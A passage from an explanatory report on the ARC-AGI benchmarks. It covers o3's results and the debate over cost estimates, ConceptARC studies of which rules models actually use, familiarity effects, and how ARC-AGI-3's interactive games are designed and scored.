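OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles, and gave no further details. The foundation publishes those tasks for training, so using them was fine in that sense. But it complicates the comparison with GPT-4o, which had no such preparation as far as the foundation reports. The foundation had not tested an o3 without the ARC training, so it couldn't tell how much of o3's improvement over GPT-4o came from those puzzles.

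ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. It accepted images, had less computing available for each question, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, though its training data from the internet probably included some of the public tasks. It solved 41% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium effort. That is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so direct training on the public tasks can't explain most of the jump. Direct training may explain some of the gap between 53% and the preview's 75.7%, but the model and the computing also changed, and nobody has separated the effects of the three changes.

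The foundation could not score the released o3 at high effort, because the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, close to the preview's result, but it tended to answer the easy tasks first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of 30%. On tasks that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answers.

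### Why reasoning models got further

In his report on the preview, Chollet describes an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human text. The model answers a prompt by retrieving and applying the program that best matches it. A larger model trained on more text stores more programs, but a new puzzle needs a combination of them that nobody has written down, and a model that answers at once has no chance to build one.

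A reasoning model can test and discard possible rules in its intermediate steps. In the row-filling puzzle, a model that answers directly must commit to the first cell of the output immediately. A reasoning model can first test the rule that the cell fills the nearest edge and find that it fits both demonstrations. It can then find that the test cell is not on an edge, drop the rule and try rows. Chollet speculates that o3 searches through many possible chains of such steps while another model evaluates which are promising, similar to how DeepMind's AlphaZero searches through possible moves in a board game.

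He presented this as speculation, and the token counts also fit a simpler process, in which the system makes separate attempts of similar length and then chooses among them. Either way, the system needs a way to choose, since ARC accepts only two answers per test input. Chollet saw this as a weakness because, as with Berman's English rules, only a model can judge the steps, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar puzzles.

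Chollet also wrote that more computing could not have got such results from GPT-4. This is probably true when GPT-4 answers directly, but Ryan Greenblatt's system had already used extra computing to raise the score of GPT-4o, a model of the same generation, from 5% to 43%. The system had GPT-4o write thousands of programs and checked them by running them. The newer models do much of the checking themselves, in their chain of thought.

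### From 3% to 90% on ARC-AGI-2

Chollet predicted in December 2024 that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, then unreleased, even with a lot of computing power. When the benchmark came out in March 2025, the estimate for the o3 preview at its cheaper setting was 4%, as Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* reports, and the released o3 scored below 3%.

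Scores then rose quickly. The results for Gemini 3 Pro in the table below come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from ARC Prize. The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both versions. The scores for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and those for a small Chinese model come from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The figures for Gemini 3 Deep Think are from Vahdati and colleagues.

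| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | about $27 | about 4% (estimate) | not given |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | not given | not given |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | not given | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 31.1% | $0.81 |
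| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | not given | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | not given | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | over 90% | "negligible" | over 90% | "negligible" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | not given | 90.4% | not given |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

In December 2025 the foundation described Claude Opus 4.5 as the top verified commercial model. An early version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had already scored 45%, but the foundation treats results for preview models as unofficial until it can retest the released version.

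The most accurate models are now close to the ceiling on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 only matched earlier top scores, at slightly higher cost. Alberto remarks that the charts for the two benchmarks now look the same, though ARC-AGI-2 had seemed far harder a year and a half earlier. ARC-AGI-2 is still clearly harder for DeepSeek's cheap model. Increasing that model's effort from low to maximum raised its score from 84% to 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 46% to 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2, but it failed a few public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at maximum effort that it had solved at high effort.

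### The case against unlimited search

The 1,024-sample run on the semi-private tasks cost $456,000. The foundation estimates that paying a person costs $5 per task, so people could have attempted the same hundred puzzles for $500. Data Phoenix reports wide criticism of the benchmark for setting no limit on computing. Since testing o3-preview, the foundation has required reported results to include their cost.

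If a score can rise because someone paid for more attempts, as with the brute-force programs of 2020, the score alone is a poor measure of how well the system finds rules. o3-preview gained 12 points between its two settings, although as far as anyone knows it was no better at the puzzles on any single attempt.

This argument is much stronger against the programs of 2020 than against o3. Even a 3 by 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways, so a thousand attempts cover very few of the possibilities, and the system had to choose among its attempts without seeing the right answer. It must have produced the right grid fairly often or recognised it when it appeared. The high price shows that o3-preview was inefficient, but it is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

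Chollet's formula for intelligence leaves out computing, so it gives little support for judging models by their cost in dollars. A company can train a model on a great many ARC-like puzzles, as the foundation suspects has happened, and the model will then need less search to solve each new one. Its cost per task falls, because that figure excludes training. By Chollet's measure, however, the model is no more intelligent, because it has had more experience.

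### One run at three prices

OpenAI had not set a price for o3-preview, so the foundation first had to guess what it cost. It has since revised the guess twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first estimate as $6,677 for the 400 public tasks at the cheaper setting. The foundation later listed the same run at $66,772. The table shows the estimated cost of the two runs at that setting under each price. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the number of tokens.

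| Estimate | Price per million tokens | 400 public tasks | 100 semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $6,677 | about $2,000 |
| March 2025 (price of o1-pro) | about $600 | $66,772 | about $20,000 |
| December 2025 (price of o3-pro) | $80 | about $8,900 | $2,680 |

The amount of computing was the same in all three cases. At the March price, the semi-private run would have exceeded the foundation's $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard, so o3-preview's 75.7% would not have qualified. The foundation's table still mixes two of the prices. It lists the public run with 6 samples at $167 per task and the one with 1,024 samples at $1,900 per task. The larger run used about 85 times as many tokens but is listed at 11 times the price.

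The choice of price also affects comparisons over time. The *Addendum* compares Gemini 3 Pro's $0.49 per task with $200 for o3-preview at about the same score, a 400-fold drop in eleven months. With the later price of $27 for o3-preview, the drop is about 55-fold.

Even the smaller figure is a very fast decline, and it weakens any fixed limit on cost, because a run that is too expensive one year may be affordable the next. Chollet had expected this decline, and when o3-preview cost several times as much as a person, he advised people to plan for models that could compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Gemini 3 Pro reached the same score at a tenth of what a person cost.

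Cheaper tokens account for only part of the decline. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Low)* lists that model at $20 per million output tokens, a quarter of the price now used for o3-preview. At Sol's price, 57 million tokens would still cost $1,140, and at a hundredth of that price they would cost $11. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than the 1,024-sample run for two cents, so it must also have used far fewer tokens. The Decoder reports that Poetiq found its loop probably cost less with GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting, because the model reached correct answers sooner.

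Counting tokens would avoid the effect of price changes, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Electricity or processor time would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish either for a single question. The foundation called cost an "initial proxy" from the start and said the industry still had to work out which measure best tracks efficiency.

### Plotting score against cost

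The foundation's leaderboard plots each system as a point on a chart, with its score on one axis and its cost per task on the other, instead of combining the two into one number. The cost axis is logarithmic, so two cents and twenty dollars fit on the same chart. Lines connect the points for one model at different reasoning levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. These lines usually rise and then flatten, because each increase in reasoning adds less to the score than the last.

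A system is on the frontier of the chart if no other system scores at least as high for less money. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro (31% for $0.81 per puzzle) and Claude Opus 4.5 (37.6% for $2.20) could both be on the frontier, since one was cheaper and the other more accurate. DeepSeek has since scored 61.4% for $0.04, which puts both far behind the frontier. A chart like this doesn't show whether the extra accuracy is worth $1.39 more per puzzle, and a reader who cares only about ability can ignore the cost axis.

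According to its late-2025 leaderboard notes, the foundation charts only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which excludes o3-preview's 1,024-sample result. It counts missing answers as wrong. The chart also includes contest entries, which have a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task.

Those entries have made ARC Prize's view of the remaining difficulty out of date. In December 2025 it wrote that the accuracy gap on the grid puzzles was mainly an engineering problem, while the efficiency gap still needed new scientific ideas. The best contest entry at that time had scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. A year later Chen's scored 91.25% within the contest's computing limit.

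The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the number of moves and does not count internal computation, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation still reports the cost separately. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% for $26,000. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet now accepts that companies may run their models with different general-purpose settings, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

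## Which rule did the model use? The ConceptARC studies

An ARC score counts correct output grids, but a solver can produce a correct grid with a rule the puzzle's designer never had in mind. In the row-filling puzzle, a single coloured cell spreads along its row. The rule "fill the row of the cell with the largest number" also fits both demonstrations, because every colour has a larger number than the black background, and it gives the right green row on the test input. The two rules give different answers only when a grid has more than one coloured cell:

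```
             input      fill the row of       fill the row of
                        every coloured cell   the largest number

new test     1 0 0      1 1 1                 1 0 0
             0 0 0      0 0 0                 0 0 0
             0 0 3      3 3 3                 3 3 3
```

A person who sees the puzzle in colour would be unlikely to think of the rule about numbers, since green is not larger than blue. The numbers are an arbitrary code for the colours, and with a different code the rule might fill the blue row instead. The rule is a shortcut, like picking the most common attributes among RAVEN's answer options.

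Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, point out that a correct answer may come from a general rule, a memorised pattern, a fragile rule of thumb or a large search. They recommend changing puzzles to tell these apart. The solver should still apply the same rule when a tester changes something irrelevant, such as the colours, and should change its answer to match when the tester changes the rule. A simpler method is to ask solvers what rule they used.

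### Asking people and models for their rules

Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues created ConceptARC in 2023 to test whether solvers understood the concepts behind ARC-style puzzles. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each task has three test inputs, for a total of 480. The tasks are simple, and people did far better than the machine solvers of the time, according to *The ConceptARC Benchmark*.

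By 2025 reasoning models had caught up. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave all 480 test inputs to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had one attempt at each and had to give an output grid and state their rule in words. They were compared with people from the 2023 study, who had seen the puzzles as pictures and also written down their rules. The table shows the share of correct grids.

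| | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73% | not tested |

Claude's score on text would have been 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. The other two models' scores would not have changed.

The team then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that still fitted the demonstrations, and rules that did not fit them. In one puzzle the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by colour number and take the second smallest, which gave the right output. In a puzzle about "above and below", o3 looked for the cells with the largest colour number. Its rule fitted because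 the stray colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations.

The next table covers only correct answers. The models worked from text and could use Python.

| | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
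| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers therefore came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify almost a fifth of people's rules. Leaving those out raises it to 9%, and counting them all as unintended would raise it to 26%, close to o3's rate. The 26% figure is unlikely, since people who solve a puzzle but explain it vaguely have usually understood it. If the unclear rules were intended as often as the clear ones, people solved about 66% of the puzzles with the intended rule and o3 about 55%, although o3 produced more correct grids.

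Classifying rules also takes judgement. When four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

A model may also state a rule that it did not use. The team found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of cases. For correct answers, a match is weak evidence of which rule the model used, because the intended rule and a shortcut can produce the same grid. Wrong answers are better evidence. For about 52% of its wrong answers on text, o3 stated an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration, and this shortcut probably caused the error. For only 9%, it stated the intended rule but misapplied it.

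The rule can also change between attempts. When the models answered 48 of the test inputs three times, their rules fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A model that uses a shortcut once may find the intended rule on another attempt.

People also choose wrong rules, but of a different kind. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs programs from people's wrong answers to ARC tasks, and these suggest that people often settle on a rule simpler than the intended one. Models sometimes choose a more complicated one. To pick out one copy of a repeated pattern, o3 wrote a five-step procedure that removes the background from each row and then looks for the shortest stretch that repeats. People's rules also referred more to objects and shapes, and the models' rules more to cells, rows and numbers.

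### The same puzzles as pictures

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* already reported in 2023 that the version of GPT-4 that accepts images did much worse on ConceptARC than the text version. Beger and Mitchell's team could also explain why the models they tested did worse with images, because they had the models' rules. With images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often got the grid size wrong, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colour codes. The team found visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's.

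So accuracy understates how often the models find the rule with images and overstates it with text. But misreading the images also kept the models from finding some rules. With text, o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the inputs, compared with 40% with images. Python probably helped because it let o3 measure the picture with image-processing software.

It is unclear which format makes for a fair comparison with people. People saw colours, so they could not have noticed which colour was coded with the largest number. Given grids of digits, they might have used some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Mitchell's team accepts the point but replies that it is disputing a different claim, that high scores on the number grids show humanlike abstraction.

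Newer models still have trouble with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual questions, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. Without seeing the pictures, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4%. The difficulty of these questions, which are not ARC puzzles, lies in looking rather than in finding a rule.

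Developers can avoid part of the problem by describing the objects in words. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) presents software that does this for the ARC-AGI-3 games. For the opening screen of one game, it gives the model a description of two identical light-blue squares, level with each other. This removes some of the perceptual work, but someone had to decide in advance which facts about a grid to report.

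### Ten test grids for each rule

A shortcut is easier to detect with more test grids, because it will eventually fail on one of them. *ConceptARC at Scale* uses a program to build 1,600 new tasks around the 16 concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. The program combines a layout (such as a rectangle with single cells around it), a way of selecting objects (such as those inside the rectangle) and an action (such as turning them green). The researchers checked every task by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

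The best of the open-weight models tested was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved all ten grids in 23% of the tasks and only some of them in another 70%, although every grid in a task follows the same rule. A shortcut that works on some grids would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes in copying a large grid.

An experiment with a small network trained only on these tasks supports the first explanation, at least for that kind of model. After training on three examples per task, the network, VARC, solved all ten grids in 2% of the tasks. With 24 examples per task, it did so in 58%. The extra examples probably ruled out many of the partial rules that fitted the first three.

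The models did best on concepts about position. Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the grids for "centre" but only 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The researchers also took two tasks with the same action and one with a different action, and measured whether Qwen's internal representations of the matching pair were closer together. In the middle layers they were closer 73% of the time, against 50% by chance. For tasks that shared one of the 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5%. The model therefore seems to have general notions of moving, removing or recolouring things, not just unrelated tricks, but the researchers have not shown that it relies on these notions when it solves a puzzle.

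### Five uses of one rule

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, test this with five further exercises on each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. For the row-filling puzzle, they would ask a model to:

- write a program that fills the row, which they run on about 300 new examples
- judge whether each of five new input-output pairs follows the rule, with no mistakes allowed
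- invent a new pair that follows the rule
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output, for instance by finding an input that would lead to a single green row

They tested five models from early 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort. They also wrote 50 new tasks by hand, called P-ARC, which the models could not have seen.

| | Training tasks: correct grid | Training tasks: all five exercises | P-ARC: correct grid | P-ARC: all five exercises |
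|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Scores fall partly because a model must pass all five exercises. A model that passes each exercise 90% of the time, independently, passes all five only 59% of the time. This effect alone would not change the models' ranking much, but the ranking does change. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equal on output grids but 20 points apart on the five exercises, and Kimi K2.5 has the lowest grid score but does about as well as Claude on the exercises.

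On P-ARC, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids that people had made, but far fewer of most kinds of computer-made errors. People's wrong grids often follow a rule close to the right one, so a solver needs a precise idea of the rule to reject them.

Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program for a task but got another exercise wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. This rules out the explanation that the model was consistently applying a slightly different rule. But each exercise took place in a new conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to work out the rule again. The contradiction may only mean that it sometimes fails to find the rule.

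A further experiment suggests that this explains most of the failures. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed all five exercises. Five different exercises exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, and repeating a single exercise five times exposed one 20.2% of the time. Repeating one exercise would therefore have revealed most of the unreliability, and a smaller part was specific to using the rule in another way.

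There is no human score for the five exercises, so we can't tell how far the models are behind people. Scores also depend on how much a test grid differs from the demonstrations. The models' programs passed on 57% to 79% of the training tasks when the new examples closely resembled the originals, but on about 3% when the examples came from Hodel's Re-ARC, which varies the puzzles more widely. In one original task, every grid is three cells wide and the position of a grey cell decides the colour of its row. Re-ARC makes the grids wider and divides them into three regions, which nobody could have inferred from the demonstrations. Failure on a new grid is evidence of a shortcut only if the demonstrations determine the answer. The row-filling grid with two coloured cells is a borderline case, since each demonstration has only one.

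The gap between correct grids and reliable use of the rule therefore persisted in the models of early 2026, at least at low effort. More reasoning narrows it. Claude passed all five exercises on 21.8% of the training tasks without extended reasoning and on 37.6% with it. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 solves 97.5% of the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, so it must rarely use shortcuts that lead to wrong answers there, but it could still often use shortcuts that happen to give the right answer.

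### Familiar numbers

A model that has seen a lot of ARC material may recognise the format and exploit its regularities. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being prompted to, which is a sign of such familiarity, though Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the familiarity helps.

Mitchell's team made a rough attempt with GPT-5.2. They replaced the ten digits in every grid with symbols such as ? and &, which leaves the puzzles unchanged, and ran the model twice on each version of the public evaluation tasks.

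| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The team concludes that the model has overfitted to the digits. The result resembles the drop that language models showed on letter strings in altered alphabets, and it is open to a similar objection. Symbols may be harder for a language model to read as a grid, whether or not it has seen ARC before. Shuffling the digits, so that 3 means blue and 1 means green, would be a cleaner test because it would keep the format and change only the code. Even if familiarity explains the whole drop, GPT-5.2 kept about four fifths of its score on ARC-AGI-1.

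Large grids also cause errors that have little to do with finding the rule. On ConceptARC's counting tasks, where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% on text and people scored 61%. On the "clean up" tasks, which require removing stray cells and copying everything else, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. Models also used unintended rules unusually often on the clean-up tasks, so copying errors do not explain the whole gap. In one such task, o3's rule gave each cell the most common colour among its neighbours instead of working out which cells formed an object.

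### Familiar puzzles

Models did worse on new puzzles than on public ones in several comparisons. The open-weight models in *ConceptARC at Scale* averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023, and 31% on the new tasks. All five models in *PotARCin* scored much lower on P-ARC than on the public training tasks. Both results fit the idea that models benefit from having seen public puzzles. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC's public training set, and Beger and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 was reportedly trained on it too.

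However, the new puzzles may be harder. The counting tasks in *ConceptARC at Scale* show the count as stripes drawn over the input grid, while the originals usually show it as a separate bar. The P-ARC team estimates that its benchmark's difficulty lies between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but checked this only by showing each task to a few of its own members. To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, researchers would have to give the old and new tasks to the same group of people.

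Training on generated look-alikes, which the foundation suspects has happened, would be harder to detect. It is not easy to do well. Nguyen and Trinh's synthetic tasks failed to improve results on real ones, though the two researchers acknowledge that they never tested whether a person or a model could infer the tasks' intended rules. A company with better generators and much more computing power might succeed.

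There is also evidence that reasoning models need to do some work on each puzzle, whatever they absorbed in training. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models that answer without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite the amount of ARC material on the internet. This doesn't settle how much work reasoning models do on each puzzle, because the look-alike method trains models on worked reasoning, which mainly helps those that reason before they answer.

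Hidden tasks protect a benchmark against memorised answers, but much less against practice on imitations of its public tasks. ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets resemble its public one in style and difficulty, so this practice also prepares a model for the hidden tasks. This applies even to Chen's winning score on the private tasks. The foundation concluded that future hidden sets must contain different kinds of tasks from any it publishes.

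## ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

The third version of the benchmark, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of games instead of puzzles. The foundation changed the format because it suspected that companies had trained models on imitations of the grid puzzles, and because puzzles leave out much of what people do when they meet something new. The solver of a grid puzzle gets all the evidence at once and knows what to produce, while the player of these games has to find out how things work and what counts as winning.

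*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test. The player must explore by choosing moves that reveal something about the game, then use the results to build a model, a set of rules that predicts what later moves will do. The player must also guess the unstated goal and plan a series of moves that reaches it. The earlier versions mainly tested model building.

### What a game looks like

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game allows some or all of the following actions: pressing one of five keys, undoing a move and clicking on any cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Like the grid puzzles, the games use no words or cultural conventions, and their names are four-character codes that give no clues about the game.

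The 25 public games have between six and ten levels each. The first is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels add new mechanics to the old ones. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe how this works in an early version of the game ls20. The player moves around a map towards a door, which opens only when a key has the right shape, and another object on the map changes that shape. The second level adds supplies that give the player more moves, and the third requires the key to have the right colour as well. In the last, the player sees only part of the map. ("Key" and "door" are the researchers' words. The player sees coloured shapes.)

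ARC-AGI-3 also has 55 semi-private and 55 private games, which are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. The foundation designed them this way to counter training on similar games.

### Testing for novelty and luck

The foundation counts two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This threshold is lenient. Suppose each game needs a 200-line program, and 150 of those lines could serve for both. A joint program would take 250 lines instead of 400, a saving of only 37.5%, so the pair would pass. If the separate programs are already as short as possible, only near-duplicates can fail, because a program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one.

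The checks against luck are stricter. Software makes up to a million random moves in each game, and these must not complete any level after the tutorial. The designers also map each game as a graph, with a node for every state and an arrow for every move, and use it to estimate how often random play would win. Their limit is one win in 10,000 tries. Random play would win the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, which is over the limit, but the designers accept some lucky wins on tutorials.

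### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar game compared with a typical successful person. For each level that an agent finishes:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the agent's number of moves and h is the human baseline, the median number of moves among people who finished the level the first time they encountered the game. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle values. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the text beside it gives 1.15 as the maximum.) An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first.

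Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 moves each:

| Level | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The total is 4.75 out of 15, or 31.7%. Without the squaring it would be 6.5 out of 15, or 43.3%. The designers square the ratio so that an agent can't score well on a level by using many times the necessary moves. They give later levels more weight because those show whether the player has understood the game.

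A second cap limits the game score to the combined weight of the finished levels, here 10 out of 15. Otherwise an agent that played the first four levels very efficiently could score 76.7% without finishing the game. If it finishes, speed on some levels can make up for slowness on others. An agent that scores 1.15 on each of the first four levels could take 23 moves on the fifth and still score 100%.

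To save money, the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the baseline on a level. This could considerably lower the score of an agent that starts slowly, because it can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the limit hardly affects the results, because a level finished that slowly would earn only 4%, but that reasoning covers only the level where the agent is stopped.

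### Why launch scores differ

These rules date from April 2026. At launch, the baseline was the second-best player on each level, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize found that in at least one game an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the minimum number of moves, which mattered a lot with so demanding a baseline. The cap also meant that players who beat the baseline on every level but one scored below 100% overall. The foundation therefore switched to the median player and raised the cap, so sources give two sets of scores for the same models. The first column comes from The Decoder's report on the launch, and the second from the April version of *ARC-AGI-3*.

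| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The new rules can't lower anyone's score, so the drop for GPT-5.4 must have another cause, perhaps a different run.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." *momom2's shortform* calls this contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. The objection is right about the human figure, because the designers kept only games that people had finished and set the baseline from the successful players.

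But the measure doesn't explain the models' failure. An agent that finished only the tutorial, at the speed of the median person, would score 1/21, or 4.8%, in a six-level game and 1.8% in a ten-level game. Models that averaged 0.5% or less were therefore failing many of the tutorials or taking far too many moves on them. Those averages date from spring 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7%.

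### Simple agents in the preview

Before the full release, the foundation held a 30-day contest in the summer of 2025 with three public and three hidden games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results on the hidden games. These are four of the entries:

| Agent | Method | Levels finished | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | learns which moves change the picture | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
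| Blind Squirrel | maps the game's states | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | maps the game's states | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

StochasticGoose, the winner, uses a small neural network that starts with no information about the game. In vc33, where the player must move objects to specified heights, it clicked almost 350 times without any effect before it learned which parts of the screen respond. Blind Squirrel records every state it reaches and avoids moves that return to earlier states or do nothing. Whenever it finishes a level, it labels the recorded states by their distance from the finish and trains a network to prefer moves that lead toward it.

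Explore It Till You Solve It, by Rudakov and colleagues, presents an agent that needs no training. The agent divides the screen into patches of a single colour, which leaves a few dozen things to click instead of 4,096 cells, and tries the ones that look most like buttons first. When it has tried everything promising in the current state, it takes the shortest known route to a state with untried moves. In the paper's longer runs, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games. It got stuck from the third level of ls20 onward, where there were too many possible states. It also carries no knowledge of the rules from one level to the next.

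They also report that random play solved six levels of the hidden games within 4,000 moves per game, one more than Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This result is better evidence about the games than about language models. The foundation acknowledged that some preview games were too easy to solve by random search, which is why the full release has its limit on lucky wins. The ranking was also based on levels finished, although Fluxonian scored higher than Blind Squirrel because it used about a ninth as many moves.

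### Three ways to misunderstand a game

To see where the models went wrong, in May 2026 the foundation examined the recorded moves and reasoning from 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate test mode because it is not visible in the official one.

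The most common error was learning what a move does without working out how it helps solve the game. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a small target picture by turning a container and dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus knew which key turned the container and which one applied the paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes GPT-5.5 as suggesting that ls20, the game with the key and the door, might be "more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". The model then spent its moves testing that idea, basing its whole strategy on a slight resemblance. Knowledge of other games should still help a player guess the rules, and it probably helps people.

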